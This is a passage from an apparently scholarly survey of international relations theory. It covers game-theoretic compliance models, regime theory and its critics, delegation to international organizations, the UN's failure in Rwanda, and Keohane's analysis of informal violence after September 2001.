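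A government that cheats once gains T − R = 2 immediately. If the other side detects it, the cheat loses R − P = 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth (R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which equals (R − P)δ/(1 − δ). Since they occur only with probability q, complying is at least as good as cheating when

T − R ≤ q(R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

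δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

A government that cheats without being detected faces the same choice in the next round, so the same threshold applies if it plans to cheat repeatedly.

If the other side always detects cheating, q = 1 and the threshold is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If it detects only one violation in four, q = 0.25 and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.6 can therefore sustain the agreement in the first case but not in the second. Inspectors who exposed every violation would let these two governments cooperate, even if the inspectors had no power to punish and the governments remained just as selfish.

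Linking issues can help too, though less than one might expect. Suppose the two governments have two identical agreements, and cheating on either one ends both. A government can respond by cheating on both at once, which doubles both its immediate gain and its possible loss, but also makes it more likely to be caught. If each violation has an independent 25 percent chance of being detected, the other side catches at least one about 44 percent of the time, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.7. If detection was already certain, linking the agreements makes no difference.

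The result shows only that cooperation is possible. Two governments that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. The model also leaves out false alarms. A fall in exports may come from the other government's secret subsidy or from a recession, and permanent retaliation after a mistake would destroy an agreement that nobody had broken. Nor does the model cover how the governments settle the terms. If they care a great deal about the future, each has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for a long time.

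The model works only under certain conditions:

- The players last long enough to suffer later for what they do now. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for instance, Russia took over its obligations under most treaties.
- Each player is identifiable, so that one that has cheated cannot come back under another name and get a fresh start.
- The players expect to meet again and do not know which meeting will be the last. If they did, both would cheat in the last round, so neither would have a reason to comply in the round before it, and cooperation would unravel back to the first round.
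- Others can see at least some of what a player does. If q = 0, the threshold is 1, and cheating pays for anyone who values the future at all less than the present.
- Others can hurt a player by ending cooperation. If R is no higher than P, it loses nothing when the agreement collapses.

States usually meet the first three conditions so easily that theorists seldom discussed them, though they matter a great deal for agreements on AI.

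### Strange's five objections

Strange dissented in the special issue with *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), Latin for "Beware! Here be dragons". She argued that the concept of a regime was faddish, imprecise, biased in its values, static and state-centric.

Strange considered regime theory a fad because it reflected American worries. All the other contributors worked at American universities, and she thought they exaggerated their country's decline. She attributed much of the apparent loss of power to Washington's own decision to give markets more freedom. She may have been right about this, but regime theory could still be correct even if American worries drew scholars to it.

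Her charge of imprecision was fairer. Some authors used "regime" for explicit arrangements, usually run with the help of an international organization, while others used it for almost any stable distribution of power. The word was also value-laden, because in ordinary speech a regime is either a strict diet or a government, which suggests more discipline and authority than world politics has. Strange also objected that Krasner's main question was how to create and maintain order. Many people in poor countries cared more about whether the order was just, and some wanted to escape from it.

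She compared regime analysis to still photographs of something that is always moving. Governments had put off applying many of the postwar monetary regime's founding articles and had changed how the system worked almost every year, yet scholars spoke as if those articles had governed it. Technology could also undermine agreements. Better ships, sonar and refrigeration invalidated the assumptions behind many long-standing agreements on fishing rights. Keohane could answer part of this criticism, since he expected governments to bend, break and renegotiate rules, but his theory did not explain where the new technology came from or whom it favored.

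Strange's last objection was that scholars who study agreements between governments let governments choose the topics, and so pay less attention to issues on which no agreement exists. In 1980 there was an agreement on satellite distress signals for ships that could afford the equipment, but no effective regime for relieving famine. These scholars also overlooked private authorities such as Lloyd's of London, the insurance market that helps determine which risks businesses around the world can afford to take. She proposed instead to trace the bargains that determine "who-gets-what", including those between governments and firms and between firms and banks.

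Krasner's definition does not require this neglect, since it refers to "actors" rather than states. *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'* likewise objects that Strange exaggerated how far the concept commits its users to a static, state-centered view. But her complaint was largely accurate about most regime research in the 1980s.

E-IR's *Cave! Alius Draco* adds a sixth objection, that regime theorists asked why states cooperate but neglected whether the results are good. The financial rules in force before the crisis of 2007 would count as a regime by Krasner's definition, yet no one could use the theory to work out what was wrong with them or what should replace them. Keohane had said that he wanted to explain the strength and extent of regimes and would leave their content and effects to others.

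### Relative gains

Realists disputed the payoffs that liberals assumed. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberals such as Keohane had misunderstood anarchy. If no authority protects states, a partner that gains more today may use its advantage against them tomorrow. States therefore care about both their absolute gains and their relative gains, meaning how their gains compare with those of others.

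Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V). V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap between them matters to the state. U is what the deal is worth to the state with that gap taken into account. The coefficient k is always above zero and is higher between rivals than between allies.

Suppose a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the first state, so it accepts. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so it refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. The first state refuses this deal whenever k is above 1.5.

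Relative gains can also make cooperation harder when a deal benefits both sides equally. In the repeated game above, a successful cheat receives 5 and its victim receives 0. With k = 1, the cheat also values the gap of 5, so its payoff rises to 10. The payoffs from mutual compliance and mutual cheating stay at 3 and 1 because neither outcome creates a gap. The discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78 when detection is certain, and from 0.8 to about 0.93 when the other side detects one violation in four.

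The formula does not quite match Grieco's argument. He described states as defensive, worried about falling behind. But if k = 1, a deal in which a state loses 1 and its partner loses 3 is worth −1 − (−3 + 1) = 1 to the state, so it should accept the loss to get ahead of its partner.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains usually matter less when there are more than two states. Suppose state A gains 3 from a deal with B, B gains 5, and C gains nothing. A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with C, which would leave A behind both. Relative gains should therefore have been a greater obstacle to cooperation between the two Cold War superpowers than among the many members of GATT.

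### Mearsheimer against the institutionalists

After the Cold War, Western governments hoped to keep the peace in Europe through organizations such as NATO and the European Community. Mearsheimer (1994) argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that this hope had little basis. He used "institutions" to mean much the same as regimes and thought they had minimal influence on what states do. He argued that the most powerful states create institutions to keep or increase their power, so institutions mostly reflect the balance of power. He granted that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he regarded it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credited the balance of power behind it.

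Mearsheimer also thought that theorists like Keohane had avoided the hardest cases. They treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and concentrated on economic and environmental issues, where a government that discovers cheating can usually recover. In military affairs, a state that trusts the wrong partner may suffer a decisive defeat before it can retaliate.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) recalled his 1990 forecasts that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. By 1995 both were admitting new members or preparing to, and NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. The forecasts were poor, but NATO's survival does not refute realism. Waltz argued in 2000 that NATO had lasted because the United States still found it useful for influencing European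 policy.

Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers disliked realism and preferred a more comforting theory, which is hard to reconcile with his own claim that states act strategically. A realist could more easily argue that powerful states value institutions as tools. But tools that work affect outcomes, so a realist who argues this gives up part of the claim that institutions have no independent effect.

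Ruggie (1995) argued that American officials after the Second World War had particular aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed those aims. If so, American power alone cannot explain why the officials built these institutions rather than others.

On military affairs, Keohane and Martin replied that information is especially valuable when governments fear the worst about one another. They accepted that relative gains sometimes matter and admitted that early work like Keohane's had underrated conflicts over who gets what. Governments often agree that they want to cooperate but prefer different terms, and an institution can help by making one set of terms the obvious choice or by showing that gains even out over time. They did not claim that institutions always matter. Keohane himself had documented the International Energy Agency's weak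 performance in the 1979 oil crisis, a case Mearsheimer cited.

Their best evidence came from Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution. International rules had long limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but hardly anyone could see the discharges, and many operators ignored the limits. Later rules required tankers to have equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Shipowners complied with these rules far more often. Because Mitchell compared different rules for the same industry, a general change in power or interests is unlikely to explain the difference. In the repeated game, the new rules raised q.

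Lisa Martin's evidence on economic sanctions is less clear. She found that governments cooperated more when an international organization was involved, but they may turn to organizations mainly when they already agree. So she also studied individual cases, including the Falklands War of 1982. Britain's partners in the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina, and Martin found that a link to negotiations over the Community's budget helped secure their support. The United States waited until war had broken out, and Japan did little. However, the Community's members had closer ties to Britain than Japan did, which may explain some of the difference, and Italy and Ireland dropped out of the sanctions in May.

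Keohane and Martin conceded that governments create institutions because of the effects they expect from them. Institutions and interests therefore tend to change together, and researchers can rarely observe one without the other.

### High compliance and shallow agreements

The same problem affects studies of whether governments keep their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states generally comply with treaties and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of means, so punishment matters little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may comply so often because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them.

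Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement. Governments that know they lack such enforcement will choose shallow agreements and then comply with them.

The repeated game shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose two governments have a discount factor of 0.7 and detect one violation in four. The agreement described earlier raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3 but needs a discount factor of 0.8, so it would fail. A shallower agreement might raise each side's payoff from 1 to only 1.5, while a government that cheated successfully would get 1.75. This agreement needs a discount factor of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so both governments sign it and comply. A researcher would record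 perfect compliance, although the governments have achieved only a quarter of the possible gain.

The argument does not show that international agreements are generally shallow. To show that a particular treaty is shallow, a researcher has to estimate what governments would have done without it, which is much harder than counting violations. Mitchell's tanker case is fairly good evidence that a treaty changed behavior, because separate ballast tanks cost money and take up space that could carry oil, so few owners would have installed them voluntarily.

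### What dropped out of view

Because regime theorists left firms and movements aside, realists could not dismiss their argument as a change of subject. Regime theorists could show that selfish states may cooperate without a world government, and say what makes this more likely. One practical implication was that negotiators who cannot agree on punishments may still achieve something by agreeing on inspections.

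But Keohane took governments' desire for agreements as given, and that desire often comes from the actors he left out. In the early 1980s DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, opposed new limits on them. In 1986 it came out in support of an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed on one in the Montreal Protocol. Regime theory helps explain why governments needed common rules and regular reports, but not why DuPont changed its position or how much that change affected US policy.

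Companies also affect whether rules work. In the tanker case, governments relied partly on insurers and classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, to make owners install the equipment. The theory gave international organizations a similarly limited role, treating them mainly as sources of information rather than as actors with their own aims.

The problem with this neglect is clearest in the monetary system. In the 1970s private banks greatly increased their lending to governments. Krasner, following Benjamin Cohen's study in the special issue, treated this as a change within the regime, because the norm that lenders should control access to credit and attach conditions to it had survived. Strange thought the shift of influence from public authorities to private lenders was the most important monetary change of the decade.

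In August 1982, a few months after the issue appeared, Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, most of which it owed to commercial banks. That November the head of the International Monetary Fund, Jacques de Larosière, told the banks that the Fund would not approve its loan to Mexico until they had promised $5 billion in new lending. The Fund could coordinate hundreds of banks that might otherwise have tried to withdraw before the others, much as Keohane's theory would suggest. But it could not rescue Mexico without the banks' money, so an account of the bargain that includes only governments and their rules leaves out one of the main parties.

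## International organizations as delegates and as bureaucracies, 1999 to 2026

Regime theorists paid little attention to officials such as the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who had bargained with Mexico's creditors largely on his own initiative. Robert Cox and Harold Jacobson's *The Anatomy of Influence* (1973) had already examined who actually made decisions in eight international organizations, but few scholars continued this work once regimes became the popular subject. From the late 1990s, two groups of scholars again treated international organizations as actors. One borrowed the theory of delegation from economics and the study of American politics, while the other drew on the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy.

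### States as principals

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets a delegate act on a principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. Campaigners and companies may influence an organization, but they are not its principals because they never gave it authority.

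Governments often cooperate without delegating. Under the Montreal Protocol, each government restricts ozone-damaging chemicals through its own laws. Governments delegate when an organization can do something they cannot easily do themselves. It may have experts that small countries lack, suggest a compromise when members are deadlocked, or judge disputes between them. It can also make a government's promises more believable, since lenders may trust a budget plan more if the IMF is checking it. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation when governments want different things, or when an organization's voting rules do not match its members' real power.

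Delegation creates a risk of slack, meaning action by a delegate that its principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, when the delegate makes too little effort, or slippage, when it moves policy towards its own preferences. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish slack from discretion and autonomy. Discretion is the freedom a principal deliberately gives a delegate to choose its methods, and autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them constantly for results.

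Principals have four main ways to limit slack:

- Contracts set out what the delegate may do and how. More precise rules leave it less discretion, as Büthe (2007) notes in a review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, but they also make it harder for the delegate to respond to events that nobody foresaw.
- Screening means choosing leaders and staff who already want what the principal wants, so that they need less supervision.
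- Monitoring can work through regular inspections and reports, or through complaints from the people the delegate affects. Complaints cost governments less, but they depend on people who know their rights and can reach someone in authority.
- Sanctions include cutting the budget, dismissing officials and taking the task away.

Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, also list institutional checks, in which principals set up several delegates with opposing interests so that the delegates restrain one another.

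These controls are weaker when a delegate has many principals. Suppose three governments want a development bank to spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of its money on environmental projects, and the bank's staff choose 70 percent. If the governments can overrule the staff only unanimously, the third will block any reduction, so the choice stands. The staff could choose anything between 20 and 80 percent. Under majority rule, the first two governments can bring the figure down to 50. If each government considers intervening as bad as a 10-point departure from its preferred figure, the staff can still choose anything from 40 to 60 percent.

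The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, a rule that protected its appeal judges' decisions when governments disagreed but also let a single government stop the judges' work. In 1998, in a case against the United States, the judges held that panels could consider unsolicited briefs from non-governmental organizations. Many governments objected, but they had no consensus to reverse the decision. Appointing judges also required consensus. As Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) recount in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, several American administrations accused the judges of exceeding their mandate and blocked new appointments. The sitting judges' terms ran out, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear appeals.

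### Environmental lending at the World Bank

In the 1980s the World Bank helped finance a highway through Rondônia, in the Brazilian Amazon. Settlers followed the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people. Environmental groups complained to the US Congress, which approves American contributions to the Bank.

Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, used the World Bank to study long chains of delegation. American voters delegate to Congress and the president, the administration instructs the American director on the Bank's board, and the board supervises the Bank's management, which supervises the staff. At any link, agents can act against the wishes of those who delegated to them, which is known as slack. Nielson and Tierney argued that member states can still regain control through staff selection, monitoring,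 procedural checks and contracts.

BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims* describes a study that sorted all the Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 into five categories: traditional, agriculture, finance, social and environment. The study found significant changes after 1985 and 1992, when congressional leaders threatened to withhold money. Traditional loans, mostly for infrastructure, made up almost half of the Bank's portfolio in 1980, but by 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types.

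Congress also changed the controls on the Bank. A 1989 law barred the Bank's American director from supporting projects with serious environmental effects unless an assessment of those effects had been available for 120 days. In 1993, again under pressure from Congress, the Bank set up an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed.

The timing supports Nielson and Tierney's argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of American threats. Environmental groups were lobbying other governments and the Bank itself in the same years, and many borrowers were becoming more interested in the environment. The categories are also based on what each loan was for, so they don't measure whether it did any good. Tamar Gutner criticized the study's methods and data, and Nielson and Tierney (2005) defended their conclusions in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*.

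It is also unclear how much of the earlier lending was slack. Nielson himself said that for a long time the Bank had done what its member governments demanded. If so, the study is better evidence that a powerful principal can change its mind and redirect its delegate than that it can catch a delegate disobeying.

### Authority of their own

Delegation theorists must specify what an organization wants before they can predict how it will use its autonomy. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), objected that this is difficult when states created the organization and wrote its mission. Unlike a lawyer, who has interests before a client arrives, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) did not exist until governments set it up. Some scholars assume that all bureaucracies want bigger budgets and more territory, yet many NATO officials opposed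 the alliance's expansion in the 1990s.

Barnett and Finnemore drew on Weber, who argued that people obey bureaucrats because bureaucrats apply impersonal rules and have expert knowledge. These qualities also give an international organization authority beyond what it gets from its member states. Its officials are most persuasive when they appear to be neutral technicians who exercise no power.

International organizations use their authority partly by classifying people. UNHCR's definition of a refugee affects who gets protection and who counts as an economic migrant. The organizations also fix the meaning of broad terms. Once "development" came to include birth rates and the organization of whole rural regions, the World Bank had grounds to intervene in both. Finally, they spread norms. UN officials who train a country's police soon find that the country also needs judges, lawyers and a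 code of law, and they promote those reforms too.

A realist would reply that these categories and norms are mostly the ones strong states prefer. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this is sometimes true but argue that scholars should test for it in each case.

### Five pathologies

Barnett and Finnemore call an organization's behavior dysfunctional when it undermines the organization's own stated goals. They recognize that the cause may be pressure from states, a fight over budgets, or contradictory demands from the wider culture. They reserve the word "pathology" for dysfunction that comes from the organization's bureaucratic culture, and describe five kinds:

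- In the irrationality of rationalization, rules become ends in themselves. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign that a mission had succeeded, and held them even where they expected voting to make ethnic conflict worse.
- Bureaucratic universalism means applying general knowledge where local conditions make it unsuitable. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the IMF prescribed roughly the budget cuts and high interest rates it had used in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not overspent.
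- In the normalization of deviance, small exceptions to a rule accumulate until they become the rule. Before 1980 UNHCR insisted that refugees return home only when return was safe and voluntary. It then gradually began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as making peace, and involuntary returns became more frequent.
- Insulation occurs when an organization gets little useful feedback, often because its staff share the same training or because nobody can easily measure success. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that the World Bank's description of Lesotho bore little resemblance to the country, but presented exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve.
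- Cultural contestation is conflict between parts of an organization that understand its mission differently. UNHCR's protection lawyers defended refugees' legal rights, while its regional bureaus were more willing to accept risky returns that might help a peace agreement or satisfy governments.

The paper predicts that any bureaucracy will show the first three to some degree. Vague missions, weak feedback and strong professional cultures make them worse and can produce the other two.

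### Rwanda, 1994

Barnett and Finnemore (2004), in *Rules for the World*, applied this account to the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend an intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide. Barnett was working on Rwanda at the American mission to the UN at the time. Hawkins and colleagues also mention Rwanda, but as a case in which critics blame states for denying peacekeepers the authority and capacity to act.

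In October 1993 the Security Council created a force of about 2,500 to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's Hutu-led government and the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front. That same week, 18 American soldiers died in Somalia, where a UN mission had been drawn into the fighting. The new force was lightly armed and relied on the consent of both sides.

On 11 January 1994 the commander of the UN mission in Rwanda, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York. An informant had told him about hidden weapons, a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw, and orders to register the Tutsi in Kigali, which the informant suspected was for their extermination. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons. The UN's peacekeeping department told him that a raid would exceed his mandate and instructed him to inform Rwanda's president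 and the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. The department did not bring the cable to the Security Council.

On 6 April attackers shot down the president's plane, and the killing began within hours. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops and lobbied for the whole force to leave. Dallaire asked for reinforcements, but for two weeks the Secretariat mostly described the violence to the Council as a collapse of the ceasefire. On 20 April Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali offered the Council three options: massive reinforcement, a reduction to about 270 people, or complete withdrawal. The Council chose the reduction the next day. By mid-July the killers had murdered perhaps 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi.

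The first pathology fits well. UN officials had developed rules about consent and neutrality to make peacekeeping work, but in April they asked whether Rwanda still met the conditions for peacekeeping when the more urgent question was how to protect civilians. Universalism fits too, since they pursued a ceasefire as they would have in an ordinary civil war, although most of the killing took place away from the front. There was also some cultural contestation, because Dallaire read his mandate more broadly than officials in New York did.

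The other two mechanisms fit Rwanda less well. Dallaire's warnings reached headquarters, so the Secretariat was not insulated from information, but it failed to pass the information on. Officials also followed their rules too strictly rather than normalizing exceptions to them. A scholar can probably find at least one of the five mechanisms in any failure, so finding some of them in Rwanda only weakly confirms the theory.

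States' reluctance to act is a strong rival explanation. Three governments had heard the January warning through their ambassadors. When Belgium sought a stronger mandate in February, the United States and Britain opposed expanding the force. On 29 April Boutros-Ghali urged the Council to consider forceful action. The Council took until 17 May to authorize 5,500 troops, and by 25 July only about 550 were in Rwanda. If the Secretariat had kept quiet because it expected states to refuse, its expectation was correct.

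In 1999, an independent inquiry commissioned by the UN and led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson found that member states had lacked the will to act and that UN officials should have shown the January cable to the Council. The unwillingness of states best explains why so few troops arrived. Bureaucratic culture helps explain why nobody presented the case for intervention to the whole Council in the first two weeks, which would at least have forced states to refuse openly.

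A delegation theorist might not count the UN's inaction in Rwanda as slack, because the most powerful principals wanted to stay out and the Secretariat did little to oppose them. Barnett and Finnemore count it as a failure because they judge an organization by its stated mission.

### Where the two accounts predict different things

The two accounts differ on whether tighter control helps. More precise rules and closer monitoring should reduce slack, but additional rules may make matters worse if officials already care more about rules than results, as the cautious reading of Dallaire's mandate suggests.

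They also differ on how closely an organization's conduct follows its formal powers. Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues compared nine secretariats in *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*. They measured formal autonomy with eight indicators, such as independent income and control over the agenda, and used interviews to learn whether staff tried to push policy or waited for instructions. Some secretariats with weak formal powers tried to push policy, while some with strong powers waited for instructions, which suggests that informal routines matter independently of the formal terms of delegation.

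*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) found that officials sometimes gained broad discretion over the design of new organizations while openly opposing what states wanted. One case was UNAIDS, the joint UN program on HIV. Delegation theorists usually expect states to give less discretion to a delegate that disagrees with them. The finding counts against that prediction but not against delegation theory as a whole, because the paper still explains it with a delegation model, in which states grant discretion to win the officials' help.

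Heldt and colleagues looked for slack in sixteen UN institutions. They found that staffing rules favoring the organization led to slack when combined either with wide access for outside groups or with both extensive authority and a vague mandate. Barnett and Finnemore also list a vague mission as a warning sign, so this result is consistent with both accounts.

Their measure of slack has a serious weakness. They inferred slack from whether states reacted by hiring an evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that states may do these things for other reasons. The measure also misses any slack that states don't punish. In 2011, UNESCO's member states voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. Heldt and colleagues describe the admission as slippage by the secretariat, but it is better understood as a disagreement among principals that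 the United States lost.

Cortell and Peterson combine the two accounts. They use an organization's professional culture to explain what its staff want, and its contract and voting rules to explain whether they get it. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, for example, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued travel warnings for the first time. Its doctors wanted to stop the disease, and they could act without prior approval from the affected governments. This combination seems sensible because it would be hard to explain with delegation theory alone why the staff wanted travel warnings rather than a larger budget, and Barnett and Finnemore do not specify when staff will succeed.

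### Dead organizations and zombies

Delegation theorists generally expect states to abandon an organization that no longer serves them, whereas Barnett and Finnemore expect some failing organizations to survive. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 and found that 218, or 39 percent, no longer existed. States can end the organizations they create, but many of these had successors, as the League of Nations did, so closing them did not always return authority to national governments. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that organizations end, which suggests that poor performance is only part of the explanation.

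International organizations can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organizations since 1950. About 52 percent were alive and functioning, 10 percent were essentially dead, and 38 percent were zombies, which continued to exist without making much progress on their goals. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy autonomously. The causation may run partly the other way, since talented people prefer to work for active organizations. Still, the finding suggests that governments that limit a secretariat's autonomy to prevent disobedience may also leave it too weak to do its job.

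Zombie organizations give some support to both the delegation and the bureaucracy accounts. States have not closed them, although the simplest version of delegation theory predicts they would, but most do too little to count as runaway bureaucracies. They probably survive because closing them takes agreement and effort, while keeping them costs each member very little.

### What the United States could take back

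Recent American withdrawals show how much authority one powerful principal can recover by itself. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In July 2025 his administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump directed American departments to withdraw from 66 organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. For the UN bodies, this meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed.

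The WHO lost its largest government donor, the United States. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, down from a proposed $5.3 billion, and the WHO later planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff. But at the same meeting, members raised their compulsory dues by 20 percent and adopted a new pandemic agreement without the United States. The United States had withdrawn its money and its consent to be bound, but it could not withdraw the authority that other governments had granted the WHO, and it gave up its vote on how the WHO would use that authority.

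UNESCO has similarly survived two departures by the United States, which left in 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that some withdrawals hasten an organization's death, but that a regional hegemon's departure can instead lead to reform, resilience or the return of members.

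States tend to regain control of a delegate more easily when they can threaten it and stay involved, since a government that has left can no longer use withdrawal as a threat. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) compares the European Commission in 2015 with the WHO in the 1990s and concludes that control is easier to recover when an organization is not fragmented and states have centralized monitoring and credible sanctions, such as budget cuts.

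The United States stayed in the World Bank, where it has about 16 percent of the votes in the main lending arm. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the Bank's emphasis on climate and urged it to finance a wider range of energy projects. That June the Bank ended its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power. Other governments also wanted this change, so American pressure may not have been decisive, but the United States was again influencing the Bank's lending from inside, as it had in 1985 and 1992.

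## Terrorist networks after September 2001

Governments create international organizations and can cut off their money, but no government had created al-Qaeda or could dismiss its leaders. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of this Islamist network, which Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. An official American commission later estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The best reason for a theory that considered only states had been their near monopoly on large-scale force, but now a small group had used force against the world's strongest state.

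### Distance as a carrier

Keohane responded to the attacks in *The Globalization of Informal Violence, Theories of World Politics* (2002), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. He used the term "informal violence" for violence by non-state actors who rely on secrecy and surprise to do great harm with small material means. He mostly avoided the word "terrorism" because each government applies it to its enemies' acts and never to its own. Informal violence becomes globalized when a network can start and direct an attack from another continent.

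Keohane thought the attacks had discredited the old assumption that distance keeps a country safe. In 1943 the American journalist Walter Lippmann had pictured his country's security as a set of concentric circles. If the United States controlled its own region and the coasts of Europe and Asia facing it, the homeland would be safe. In the 1950s, nuclear missiles made that picture obsolete for wars between superpowers. Keohane argued that a sharp fall in the costs of travel and communication had now done the same for informal violence, which could now cross distances that had once been a barrier. He did not think this was wholly new, since pirates had attacked across oceans in the seventeenth century.

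If distance no longer protects a country, remote places matter more. Lippmann and Morgenthau had opposed the Vietnam War because they thought Vietnam unimportant to American interests. By the same reasoning, Afghanistan was among the least important countries, and Washington all but ignored it for most of the 1990s. In October 2001, American aircraft began bombing it. The following year, the US government stated in its National Security Strategy that failing states threatened America more than conquering ones did. According to Reilly (2004), in *The Growing Importance of the Failing State*, non-aligned countries feared that great powers would regularly intervene in weak ones.

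The word "carrier" is a slight exaggeration. The hijackers needed visas, flying lessons and seats on airliners, and governments can make all of these harder to get. Al-Qaeda also needed somewhere to train. In *Worlds in Collision*, Booth and Dunne (2002) describe its bargain with the Taliban, the Islamist movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda gave the Taliban money and military help in their civil war, and the Taliban let it run a dozen or so training camps. Booth and Dunne concluded that al-Qaeda flourished where states were weak or absent, and that the attacks underlined how powerful states still were.

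### Two asymmetries

Keohane explained how such a small group could hurt a superpower by using asymmetrical interdependence, which he and Nye had applied to trade and oil. Russia could have destroyed American cities at any time, but this gave it no power over the United States because the United States could do the same to Russia. Al-Qaeda's position differed in two ways.

The attackers had better information than the American government. Anyone could learn about American targets, because the United States is an open society, but American agencies knew little about who the attackers were or where they lived, and failed to put together what they did know. The attackers' beliefs also gave them an advantage. Some of bin Laden's followers expected a reward in heaven for dying in an attack, so they did not fear retaliation as a government would. *Beyond the Realist Theories* (Nuruzzaman 2005)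 quotes a June 2002 speech in which President George W. Bush made a similar point, saying that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend".

Keohane concluded that scholars had understood power well enough but had "over-aggregated" it. They had added a state's strengths into one total and overlooked that a state could be overwhelmingly strong in most respects and very vulnerable in one. He thought the oil shock of the 1970s had shown the same thing.

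Keohane's argument explains al-Qaeda's ability to do damage better than its ability to win concessions. Bin Laden wanted American forces out of Muslim countries, and the United States responded by sending far more. It did withdraw most of its troops from Saudi Arabia in 2003, one of bin Laden's main demands, but by then it had overthrown the Iraqi government that those troops were there to contain. Keohane claimed only that the two asymmetries gave terrorists a short-term advantage and made them a long-term threat.

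### Resolution 1373

Keohane also used the American response to test institutionalist theory, which holds that international institutions matter wherever states cooperate extensively. He borrowed a standard from Waltz, who thought a theory gains most support when leaders do what it predicts despite strong reasons not to. The Bush administration seemed a suitable test because it had acted alone on global warming, money laundering and the trade in small arms, and the president's speech to Congress on 20 September did not mention the United Nations.

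Eight days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which the United States had proposed. The resolution required every state to suppress the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. The resolution also created a committee to receive reports on what governments had done. Earlier binding resolutions had usually dealt with a particular country or conflict, but this one imposed general duties on all states with no end date.

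Keohane thought the UN Security Council contributed what the political scientist Inis Claude had called collective legitimation in the 1960s. The UN had no troops to offer, and banks and national regulators froze suspected terrorists' money, but a president whose voters respected the UN would gain support by complying with the Council's resolution. A ruler whose people sympathized with bin Laden could tell them that defying the Council might bring sanctions or even war. The resolution therefore made it politically easier for both leaders to cooperate, even if neither cared about the UN's principles. Going to the Council was also quicker for Washington than seeking support from more than 150 governments separately.

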